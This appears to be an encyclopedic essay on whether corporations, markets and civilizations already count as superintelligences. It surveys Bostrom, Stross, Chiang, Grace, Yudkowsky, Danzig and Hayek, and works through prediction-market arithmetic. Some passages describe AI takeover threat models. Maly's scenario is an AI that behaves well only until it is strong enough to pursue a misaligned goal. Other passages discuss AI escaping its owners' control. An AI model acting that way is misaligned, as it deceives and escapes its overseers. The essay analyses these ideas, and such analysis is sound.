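# Whether corporations, markets and civilizations already count as superintelligences

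## What the question asks

Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. The word usually comes up in arguments about future machines, but some writers think superhuman intelligence is much older than computers, and point to business corporations, markets, or human civilization as a whole. Others reply that such collectives do more work than any person could, but lack the speed, the single purpose and the power to redesign themselves that would make a superintelligence a new kind of thing.

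No single person can design an airliner, because the engines, the wing, the flight software and the cabin systems each take a career to master. Boeing has designed many. Designing aircraft is intellectual work, so Boeing is better than any living person at one kind of intellectual work. This lends some plausibility to the claim that Boeing is a superintelligence.

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, applies the same argument to SpaceX and its rockets in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. He accepts it as far as rockets go, but points out that a calculator also beats everyone at arithmetic without being a superintelligence in the sense people worry about. Real firms use AI systems, and a company with a superintelligent program would be superintelligent just because of that program, so Miles sensibly assumes from the start that a corporation consists only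 of people.

People want different things from the answer. Miles describes some who conclude that corporations are already a menace, with goals that differ from humanity's, and that governments should rein them in or abolish them. Others look at two centuries of rising wealth and conclude that if this is what superintelligence does, artificial superintelligence is nothing to fear. A third group hopes to learn how to control AI from the laws and institutions that keep companies more or less in check. All three groups need the comparison with AI to hold in the respects their arguments depend on.

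### Optimizers and superintelligences

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between a weak term and a strong one. The weak term is "optimizer", meaning a process that reliably steers outcomes towards some measure, whether or not it has a mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks every possible outcome by the measure in question. If *n* of the *N* possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the process reached, its optimization power is log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. A process that lands among the best thousandth of outcomes scores about ten bits, and one that lands among the best millionth scores about twenty. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody could do this calculation for most real problems, but the formula is useful as a definition of "steering".

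The formula doesn't require a mind. *The ground of optimization* (2020), by Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system without a separate agent. Such a system is a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Biological evolution optimizes without a planner. It is extremely decentralized and, as *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) observes, has no target written down anywhere.

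By this standard Boeing is plausibly an optimizer, and a stock exchange may be one too. Evolution also qualifies, so qualifying is not much of a distinction. Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for the narrower "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering well in many unrelated fields without wasting resources. A reader of his essay objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and asked what sets intelligence apart. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization in any one domain. The objection applies more strongly to a firm than to a person, because a firm like Boeing has a great deal of money and simply buys some of what it achieves.

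The standard definition of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Bostrom's definition as any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of human beings in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

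Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines an emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the original speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

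Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The word "current" seems to exclude every existing firm, and critics dispute whether he should have set the threshold there. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, nonetheless ranks corporations closest to this form because they can do enormous jobs that split into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone.

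A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains the idea with the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not discover calculus even if there were more of them or they thought faster.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, makes the same distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The notes suggest that the second form, collective intelligence, seems less like a separate way of being intelligent than a means to the other two, since people band together to finish sooner or do better work. If so, calling Boeing a collective intelligence leaves open how much faster or better it thinks.

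### Firm, market, civilization

The claim also has three different subjects, and writers move between them more freely than they should.

Of the three, a corporation is the most like a person. It has managers who can give orders and a budget that limits what they can try. It also has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. If Boeing's board decides to cancel an aircraft, work on that aircraft stops.

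A market has rules and prices, but no one is in charge of it. In the market for airliners, for example, Boeing and Airbus each want the other to lose the next order. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* summarizes microeconomics as starting from people and companies who each optimize a measure of their own, with goals that often conflict. Economists can model the outcome of that conflict, but this does not yet show that the outcome is anyone's goal.

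A civilization contains firms and markets, as well as science, law and language. The aerodynamics behind Boeing's wing came largely from universities and public laboratories, and a government regulator decides whether the finished aircraft may carry passengers. On this view, Boeing was where much accumulated knowledge came together, not the aircraft's designer.

An argument that works for one of these may fail for another. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives an example. Anyone who thinks they can reliably predict ten per cent moves in the shares of large American companies over a month is mistaken, so in this respect the market's estimates are better than any one person's. But prices do not choose between plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on trading and get the market to design a thorium reactor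 that no human could improve on. Firms do choose between plans, but often visibly badly. Their share prices commonly jump when they fire a chief executive or drop a mistake that outsiders had recognized for years. We therefore can't infer from accurate prices that Boeing is wise, or from Boeing's ability to build things that a market could build them too.

Whether civilization counts as a superintelligence depends partly on what it is compared with. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people talk about human-level AI, Bostrom's unit of comparison includes both the single human being and "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity." Humanity cannot exceed its own combined capability, but it easily exceeds one person's, at least on tasks where people can pool their efforts.

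Bostrom distinguishes what each of his three forms of superintelligence can do directly from what it could do by first building one of the others. He thinks this indirect reach is the same for all three. An advocate for civilization could make a second mistake by using this to argue that human civilization could do whatever a superintelligent machine could, since it could build the machine and have it do the work.

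*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), deliberately defines superintelligence in a way that excludes corporations. To qualify, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, which would not be enough for them to build a superintelligence first. The report compares such a group to a whole specialized research field or a large corporation, so Boeing cannot be a superintelligence under this definition, because a superintelligence has to beat groups like Boeing. The report sets the bar this high partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, since one artificial superintelligence might itself consist of millions of running copies. The definition is reasonable for the report's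 purpose, but it settles the question by stipulation and will not satisfy someone who thinks corporations are dangerous in the way AI might be.

### Two questions, four tests

The question about Boeing can be split into whether a collective outperforms an individual and whether it has the other properties that people expect of a superintelligent agent. Collectives plainly outperform individuals at a great many tasks, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. The disagreement is about the second question, and much of the confusion comes from treating evidence on the first as if it settled both.

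Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as something much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no individual can, because they "are not intellects" and because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

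The second reason is better than the first, which comes close to assuming what the other side denies. The second cites a failure at a particular task, although it is a stronger argument against science than against Boeing, because people can phone Boeing and get an answer. Bostrom's later work is also more permissive on this point. According to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his 2014 book, he accepts governments, among other things, as potential intelligent systems.

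Four tests give the second question some content.

1. Quality of thought: can the collective reach ideas, and recognize them as good, that its best member could not?
2. Speed: can it finish one piece of thinking sooner than a person would, as well as finishing more pieces at once?
3. Unity of goal: does the whole steer consistently towards one measure, or do its members pull it in several directions?
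4. Self-modification: can it redesign the processes by which it thinks, and then use the improvement to make the next redesign better?

Goal-directedness and self-modification, the last two, are not strictly parts of intelligence. They are on the list because the alarm about superintelligence relies on them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one exact notion of goal-directedness, utility maximization, which means always doing whatever scores highest on a particular scale given one's beliefs. For a great many scales, a utility maximizer has a reason to get control of nearly everything, because nearly everything is useful for something. That reasoning does not apply to a large, clever committee with no settled aim. Self-modification matters because an intellect that can improve its own thinking might not stay near the level it had when people first encountered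 it.

The novelist Charles Stross and the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers hold that corporations are already artificial agents; Stross calls them slow AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge that no single mind could hold. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the more modest view that some organized groups are agents in their own right. Bostrom and Arbital deny that corporations are superintelligences, while Miles answers "kinda". One commenter on the Arbital entry writes that corporations may well fail Bostrom's definition, but that this has little bearing on what people use the analogy for, and that an "idealized corporation" is still a better starting picture of advanced AI than an idealized human being.

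## The claim that corporations are slow artificial intelligences

In December 2017 Stross told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs, which people developed no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844. He put the talk on his blog as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). The later date is that of Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act, which let anyone set up a company by registering and paying a fee. Before then, a founder needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross quoted the first English treatise on corporate law, which defines a corporation as many individuals united in one body with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and whatever powers its design gives it, and asked the audience if that sounded like a piece of software.

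The comparison was already several years old when Stross gave his talk. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, called corporations intelligent agents that already live among us, but judged the risk of a robot takeover very small. Tim Maly made the point in 2013 in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a post on his blog Quiet Babylon. Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, published a BuzzFeed essay centred on the same idea in the same month as Stross's talk, and Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) welcomed Stross and Chiang as allies.

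Later writers have extended the idea beyond companies. Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) treats all three as members of one family. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, is interested in how to supervise AI. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) compares the rise of the market system to the cells of a slime mould congealing into one body. (A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the word is also a nickname for large language models.) The economist Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) adds democracies and calls all of these "slow-AI" systems because they process information and coordinate millions of people by rule. Asimov's Addendum's *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) returns to Danzig's scheme.

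Calling corporations "slow AI" is a weaker claim than calling them superintelligences, and several of these writers would reject the stronger claim. Kuipers thinks that a corporation has no imagination of its own and is much worse at design than a talented individual. Stross doesn't expect a superintelligence of any kind. He described the singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving machines become too advanced for humans to understand, as a Christian heresy warmed over for atheists. *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with markets and bureaucracies and is openly skeptical of stories about machines that remake the galaxy. So someone can accept that corporations resemble AI and still hold almost any view about how dangerous AI is.

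### The features that are supposed to match

Corporations are artificial because a legal act creates them. Kuipers argues that they are also intelligent agents as defined in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Even a thermostat meets this definition, so Kuipers also describes how a company thinks. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, and most of it in the heads and skills of its staff. It draws conclusions partly through fixed business processes and partly through decisions by individual employees, which colleagues check against the company's goals before anyone acts.

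Corporations alarm people because their goals are narrow. Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything within reach into them, regardless of what this does to its makers. He called Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX a maximizer of payload in orbit. Beneath these visible goals, he said, every company has the same hidden goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that doesn't make money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one.

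Economists and lawyers dispute whether real firms maximize anything so consistently, and Stross himself weakened the claim. He conceded that existing corporations have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. His most frightening example is also a group of industries rather than a single corporation. He said that the car industry alone was not a pure paperclip maximizer, and that one had to add the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers to see the outline of a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads. That system may be as harmful as he said, but it has no board or common owner, and it is not an agent with a charter and a goal.

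Legal personhood is an odd item on a list of resemblances between corporations and AI, since AI systems don't have it. The comparison can show, though, that a legal system can give standing to something that isn't human. Kuipers dislikes the phrase "legal person" and prefers "legal agent". He points out that lawyers usually trace the idea in America to an 1886 Supreme Court case, but it appears only in the court reporter's headnote, which has no legal force. His more serious objection is that a society can assign rights and duties to people because each person is one individual and new ones take years to raise, but companies can split, merge, own one another, or set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. Software is at least as easy to copy, so the comparison with AI is useful here.

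Companies also have no fixed lifespan. Kuipers calls them potentially immortal and thinks this matters most for money, since compound interest becomes powerful only after several decades. But according to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now, largely because companies buy one another. Kuipers and Stross can both be right, because a company can last indefinitely but the ordinary firm doesn't outlive its founders' children. Companies that live long enough to accumulate wealth in the way Kuipers describes are therefore rare.

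Finally, staff are replaceable. Stross compared employees to the replaceable cells of a body, and said that companies now keep people only while they do the job more efficiently than software would. He extended this to the people at the top, such as Harvey Weinstein, who had just been removed from the film company that bore his name.

### Apple and its founder

Kuipers uses a similar dismissal as evidence for the boldest part of the analogy, that a large company is an agent in its own right. In 1985 Apple forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs, which Kuipers argues could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He allows that a tiny company may be indistinguishable from its owner and claims only that independence grows with size. In a large firm, even the chief executive keeps the job only while colleagues see his or her actions as consistent with the company's goals.

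The argument proves that Apple was not Jobs, and the same reasoning works for any other single member the company could dismiss. It doesn't yet prove that Apple was an agent, because a group of other people might have dismissed him. If four friends stop inviting a fifth to dinner, we don't need to treat the group as an agent to explain it.

Kuipers anticipates this objection. He grants that Jobs's dismissal resulted from a political struggle among senior managers, but he thinks the struggle was also how Apple made up its mind. He compares it to rival groups of neurons in a brain, some exciting and some inhibiting, until one group wins and the person acts. The comparison shows that both descriptions could be true, but not that we need to describe Apple as having made up its mind. We talk about what a person wants because no neuron wants anything, whereas Apple's managers had opinions about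 Jobs and could have explained them.

A goal that stays the same while the people change would be better evidence of a separate agent. Kuipers says that a company's internal checks do a good job of stopping any one powerful person from changing its priorities, and his case would be much stronger if this were generally true. Apple isn't a good example, because its priorities changed a great deal after it took Jobs back in 1997.

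Phil Goetz's *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI", an AI whose goals conflict with ours) makes a cleverer argument for the same conclusion. Goetz imagines an employee, Joe, who wants more money for himself. If Joe were using Apple for his own purposes, Apple would try to make Joe rich, but it tries to make itself rich instead. The company seems to have picked up the form of Joe's desire, with "me" now referring to the company. Nobody consciously using Apple for selfish ends would make that substitution, so Goetz thinks the value belongs to the company.

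Goetz also claims that corporations want status, allies, independence and power, much as people do, although they have no bodies and very different needs. He infers that human values are a predictable response to competition among minds of a certain level, and that companies' values may be a guide to the values AIs will start out with.

Readers of the post found simpler explanations. Making money for Apple is a roundabout way of making money for Apple's shareholders, so the "me" in the company's goal may just be its owners. High executive pay at American firms suggests that insiders sometimes use the company for their own ends. One reader also noticed that companies lack some of the values people care about most, since they rarely get bored and don't give one another money without expecting something back. The larger inference from companies to AIs fails because companies consist of people.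 It is unsurprising that their wants are somewhat human, and this tells us very little about a mind with no people in it.

### The charge of projection

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argues that technology companies behave like the AI in an example of Elon Musk's. The AI is told to pick strawberries, and as it redesigns itself to do this better, it decides to cover the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang sees the same pursuit of a single aim, with no thought for the consequences, in startups, which would all like to grow exponentially, destroy their rivals and end up with a monopoly. He concludes that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it imagines unrestrained capitalism, "a devil in their own image". He thinks these fears are sincere but don't reflect a real threat, and that people should worry instead about the power of Google,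 Facebook and Amazon.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the resemblance, since evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for getting elected and capitalism for money, and a future superintelligence would be one more optimizer with little built-in concern for everything else people value. But he objects to the conclusion Chiang draws from it. Stars resemble fusion power plants for good physical reasons, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

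Alexander objects equally to the amateur psychology. He says he hesitates to accuse even his own patients of projection, or attributing their own faults to someone else, because the accusation lets a listener dismiss a fear without checking it. He describes would-be therapists who told a woman who believed her husband hated their children that the hatred was really her own, and who were then shocked to learn that he was abusing the children. Alexander also argues that the method can explain anything, and gives a mock explanation of black holes as the fantasy of superstar physicists who suck up all the university's money.

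The history of worry about superintelligence also counts against Chiang, because Silicon Valley's character can't explain an argument that began elsewhere. Alexander traces the worry to Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, and says that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to introduce it. An economist complained in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) that readers never find out whether Chiang thinks AI is a problem. Chiang does take a position, because he says the fears about AI don't reflect a real threat, but his technical evidence for this is thin. He observes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, couldn't help a robot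 scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen. That was a fair remark about one program in 2017, but it has no bearing on the more general systems that followed.

Chiang has one argument about AI that doesn't rely on anyone's psychology. Most adults can ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He calls this ability insight, and he finds it strange that an AI could be clever enough to conquer the world but lack it. He says companies lack it too, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for using their own insight.

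His own example undermines his argument. If a company full of people with insight can carry on regardless, then insight somewhere in the system isn't enough to change what the system does. Alexander makes the same observation about Facebook, which "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because the people in it do, but has no incentive to act on it. An AI could likewise understand that nobody wanted the strawberry fields and not care. Read this way, the corporate analogy is evidence against the hope that a very intelligent system would recognize its goal as misguided and stop pursuing it.

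In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky says that moving from "corporations resemble dangerous AIs" to "corporations are the real danger" is derailing, unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. In a comment on Goetz's post, he added that people who call corporations superintelligences seldom say the same of governments or churches, which suggested to him that they had chosen their target first. This is a little hasty, since Goetz's readers did discuss governments and religions, and Kuipers puts both in the same category as companies. One reader also asked, mischievously, whether Yudkowsky's own research institute, a nonprofit corporation, was an unfriendly AI.

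The danger from corporations may add to the danger from AI, because companies are the most likely builders of very powerful AI. If Chiang is right about what companies reward, the first such system may come from one that gives its staff little reason to stop and ask whether building it is wise.

### The tolerable precedent

Other people find the record of companies reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but adds that they have also been a great force for good and mostly obey the law. It argues that machines running companies would have to make money in the same market and under the same rules, so life with them would resemble life now, with cheaper goods and more leisure.

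Katja Grace develops the idea more carefully in the AI Impacts essay cited earlier for its definition of goal-directedness. She writes out the standard argument that AI threatens human survival and replaces "AI" with "corporation". The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, since goal-directed behaviour pays.
2. Their goals are likely to be bad for people, because useful goals that are also safe are hard to find and hard to instil. A company that only maximizes revenue may do well for a time and then pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.
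3. A set of capable corporations with bad goals would take control of the future, either by a rapid leap in ability or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Every step of the argument sounds about as plausible for corporations as it does for AI, yet hardly anyone expects a company like Boeing to cause human extinction, so the argument proves too much. Grace anticipates that defenders will say corporations are different because they are made up of people, who can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. She answers that the argument should then mention those differences, because it doesn't currently rely on them. At the end of the essay she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

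This seems logically right. The argument for AI risk can't rest only on AI systems being capable and goal-directed. It has to claim that they will differ from companies in specific ways, and its proponents do claim this. A company employs a small fraction of humanity, and its staff only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, so it has no clear route to becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Its employees can also refuse to cooperate or tell outsiders. A commenter on the forum version of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, observes that big companies struggle to keep a large conspiracy from leaking, whereas an AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself.

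Yudkowsky's Arbital entry also argues that the motives of the people at the top limit what a corporation does. Even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans who would balk at being turned into paperclips. If a chief executive arranged the murder of a rival, the company would get most of the benefit and the executive would risk prison. A corporation therefore seldom pursues an interest that conflicts with the private interests of everyone in it. It also operates among other companies, governments and an opinionated public, all of which think at human speed. Yudkowsky calls it the fallacy of "precedented, therefore harmless" to infer from this record that superintelligence would be no more dangerous. The precedent would be reassuring only if superintelligence shared what made companies safe, and on his account that was their human members, which an AI would lack.

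Maly's blog post suggests a further reason to distrust the record. He imagines that designers give an AI a goal close to, but not the same as, human welfare. The AI behaves well while that is the best way to reach its goal, and stops once it is strong enough to have a better way. Maly thinks profit may be a goal of this kind. On his account, companies long made money by inventing things and improving customers' lives, then grew powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. He admits that the idea needs about a million caveats, and as economic history it certainly does. But it shows that we can't tell from a long run of good behaviour whether an agent means well or has the wrong goal and is still weak.

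Companies are also a misleading sample, because they are not the most powerful organizations humans have built. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any firm, and if the analogy is a guide to what very powerful artificial agents do, the strongest organizations should count most. Governments have a much worse record than companies. They have built nuclear arsenals large enough to do terrible harm and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power over their own people and brought disaster on them. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but it isn't obvious that this will remain true as technology advances.

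Governments also explain part of the companies' good record. No state lets a firm keep its own nuclear weapons, though a firm might well want some if it could have them. Grace describes tolerable behaviour by agents that live under a stronger one, but a superintelligence might have nothing stronger above it. The otherwise cheerful essay on Edge predicts that governments will run the first superintelligent machines, and argues that this would be much more hazardous because governments make their own laws.

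None of this shows that AI will be worse than companies or governments. The analogy can show that a powerful artificial agent with imperfect goals need not be fatal, which matters because some versions of the case for AI risk imply otherwise. But it can't quantify the risk, and the conclusion depends on which organization AI is compared to.

### Lessons in control

The most practical use of the analogy is to try to learn from companies how to control AI, and Danzig develops this idea in the most detail. Markets, bureaucracies and machine-learning systems all reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, boxes on a form or strings of digits, and look for patterns in them. He thinks this makes all three powerful but also explains why they can handle context so badly. He also wrote that machines only correlate and never grasp causes, which was a common description of deep learning in 2022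 but is now doubtful. All three are also opaque, and he thinks people mind this to very different degrees. People who merely use a system seldom care how it works, while those it judges mostly resent not being understood. Only the officials who oversee it really need to see inside, and they never see everything.

This leads him to a proposal about testing AI systems. Engineers usually check a machine against a specification, approve it, and then watch mainly for wear. Organizations also train and examine a junior official, but then they grant a little authority, keep and audit records, and widen or withdraw the authority in light of experience. Danzig thinks that an AI system which changes over time and meets situations its designers never foresaw is more like the recruit than the machine, so its approval should never be final. This advice doesn't require companies or ministries to be superintelligent,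 or even to be agents, which may be why it is the soundest idea to come from the analogy.

Corporate law also shows how much interpretation a short goal can need. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held, in a case against Ford, that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Kuipers follows this goal through decades of litigation over whether a board may fight off a takeover, whether it may consider employees and the community while doing so, and when it must take the highest price. He concludes that directors may serve other interests if they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. The goal needed all this interpretation even though people on both sides broadly understood what it meant, which may be a caution for anyone who hopes to control an AI by writing down a short goal.

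The record of controlling corporations is not especially encouraging. Stross describes two ways regulators fail. The industry may capture them, because the people who understand a complicated technology mostly come from the firms that sell it, or they may act too late. The European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s, but it took effect in 2011, when there were already other ways to track people. Chiang finds it ironic that anyone plans to teach ethics to machines when society has failed to teach it to corporations.

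Danzig is more hopeful about regulation, but in his account it usually follows a disaster. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929. Congress tightened accounting rules after the internet bubble burst in 2001, and more regulation followed the financial crisis of 2008. This way of learning works only if regulators can still learn after the disaster, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that they could.

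Many of the usual controls on corporations also work through the people inside them. A court can send a director to prison, and neighbours can shame an executive. Kuipers holds that a corporation can't feel shame or guilt itself, and he proposes that companies use the moral sense of their human members instead of subordinating it to profit. An AI has no human members to appeal to or punish. Courts could still punish the firm that built it, which may be enough if the AI remains under its owners' control but would achieve very little if it has escaped.

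Societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and Danzig expects machine intelligence to allow far less time. He would use some of that time to prepare the lawyers, auditors, economists and inspectors who will have to supervise it. In 2022 he described the priorities of the day as tons for developing and buying the technology, pounds for training those who use it, and ounces for those who will regulate it.

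## The claim that markets know more than anyone in them

The claim about markets concerns knowledge, whereas people who call corporations slow AIs mostly worry about the goals corporations pursue. The market claim comes from a dispute in the first half of the twentieth century, when economists argued about whether a central board could run a whole economy as well as competing firms do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could, because it would never get the knowledge it needed.

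Hayek thought his colleagues paid too much attention to scientific knowledge, most of which a well-chosen committee of experts might command. A great deal of other useful knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, who has an unused skill, or where there is spare stock. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling space that would otherwise go unused on tramp steamers, which are cargo ships with no fixed route. Little of what the shipper knows would interest a scientist, and most of it will be out of date next week. He also can't send it to planners as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they also need to know something about everyone else's circumstances, and Hayek asked how much.

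Hayek's answer was that each person needs to know very little. Suppose a new use for tin turns up, or a source of tin disappears. He thought it significant that the users of tin don't need to know which. The price goes up and they use less. The few people who know of the new demand send tin towards it, and others who notice the resulting gap fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to substitutes for tin, substitutes for those substitutes, and products that contain any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know the original cause.

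Hayek wrote that this is the solution a single mind might have reached if it had possessed all the information, but he insisted that no such mind exists. The tin example supports the claim that the market knows more than anyone in it, if the claim means that the adjustment takes account of more facts than any one person holds. The claim could also mean that the facts come together somewhere, which Hayek denied. The price carries less information about the mine than any miner has, and a manufacturer can't tell from it whether a shaft has flooded or a new alloy has raised demand. The cause can matter, because a manufacturer who knew that the mine would reopen in a month might wait, while one who knew of a lasting new use would look for another metal.

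*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) tells the same story in the voice of a pencil, which says that nobody on Earth knows how to make it. Milton Friedman, in his introduction to the essay, adds that none of the thousands of people who contributed did so because they wanted a pencil, that some of them had never seen one, and that no central office gave them orders. The pencil's claim is slightly overstated, since the owner of a pencil factory knows how to make pencils once the wood and graphite arrive. But nobody knows how to make everything that goes into one, and nobody needs to. Boeing's managers, by contrast, must at least know which parts they have ordered.

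### Three gamblers

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives an exact mathematical version of what Hayek described in words. It is about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 53 cents amounts to a forecast that the event has a 53 per cent chance of happening.

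They assume that every trader bets by the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule for making money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Traders who give the event a probability *p* higher than the price *m* spend the fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on contracts. If *p* is lower than the price, they bet (*m* − *p*)/*m* of their wealth against the event. Someone who agrees with the price stays out, and someone who thinks it badly wrong bets heavily. Bets for and against the event balance when the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

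Suppose three traders have $100 each and put the probability of an event at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The price is the average, 0.533. If the event happens, the traders end up with these amounts.

| Trader's probability | Bet | Wealth afterwards | Share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $43.75 against | $56.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | $6.25 against | $93.75 | 0.3125 |
| 0.8 | $57.14 for | $150.00 | 0.5 |

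The last column shows the weights that Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating on evidence, would give. Each trader is first treated as equally likely to have the right probability. Each starting weight is then multiplied by the probability that trader gave to what happened, and the results are rescaled to add up to one, giving 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5. Nobody in the market did this calculation, but the payments from losing bettors to winning ones had the same effect. If a similar question comes up and all three traders keep their old opinions, the evidence will still have moved the market's forecast, to a new price of 0.6125.

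Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a hundred such traders, with fixed opinions chosen at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, which makes this an unusually clear case of a group learning something that none of its members learns.

We can compare the market price with the traders using a log score, which adds up −ln of the probability a forecaster gave to each thing that happened, so a lower total is better. Even if an adversary picks the outcomes, the market's total is at most ln(1/*w*) worse than that of any trader who began with a share *w* of the wealth. With three equal traders, this limit is ln 3, or about 1.1. It doesn't grow with the number of questions, so across a thousand questions the market averages at most about 0.001 a question worse than its best trader, and nobody has to know beforehand who that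 is.

If everyone bets the full Kelly amount on every question, the market can come close to its best trader over a whole run of questions but can never do better. This is because the probability that the prices imply for a run of outcomes always equals the average of the traders' probabilities for that run, weighted by their starting wealth. If the event in the example happens twice, the prices imply a probability of 0.533 × 0.6125, or 0.327. The traders' probabilities were 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64, which also average 0.327. The average of three probabilities is at least a third of the largest, which is where the ln 3 comes from, and never more than the largest.

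This is a problem for the claim that markets know more than anyone in them, and it remains true even when traders know different things. Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and one is an expert on Florida frosts and the other on the Brazilian orange harvest. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the event they understand and 0.5 to the other, and both events happen. If both traders bet on both events, the prices are 0.7 and then 0.643, which multiply to 0.45, the same as the product of each trader's own probabilities. Pooling gained nothing because, on each question, the uninformed trader's guess pulled the price away from the expert's probability. If each trader bets only on the event they understand, both prices settle at 0.9, and the product is 0.81.

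Beygelzimer and colleagues model traders who hold back like this, each staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. The price then becomes an average of their opinions, weighted by confidence as well as wealth. They show that staking a fraction is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on an opinion partway between one's own and the price, so a trader who holds back is in effect learning from the others. But when every simulated trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging after the frequency of the event had settled, as if recent events counted for more than old ones.

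A market can combine more knowledge than any one trader has, but only if its traders know different things and have some idea of where their knowledge stops. Hayek's shipper probably fits this description, though many people who bet on elections may not.

### Orange juice

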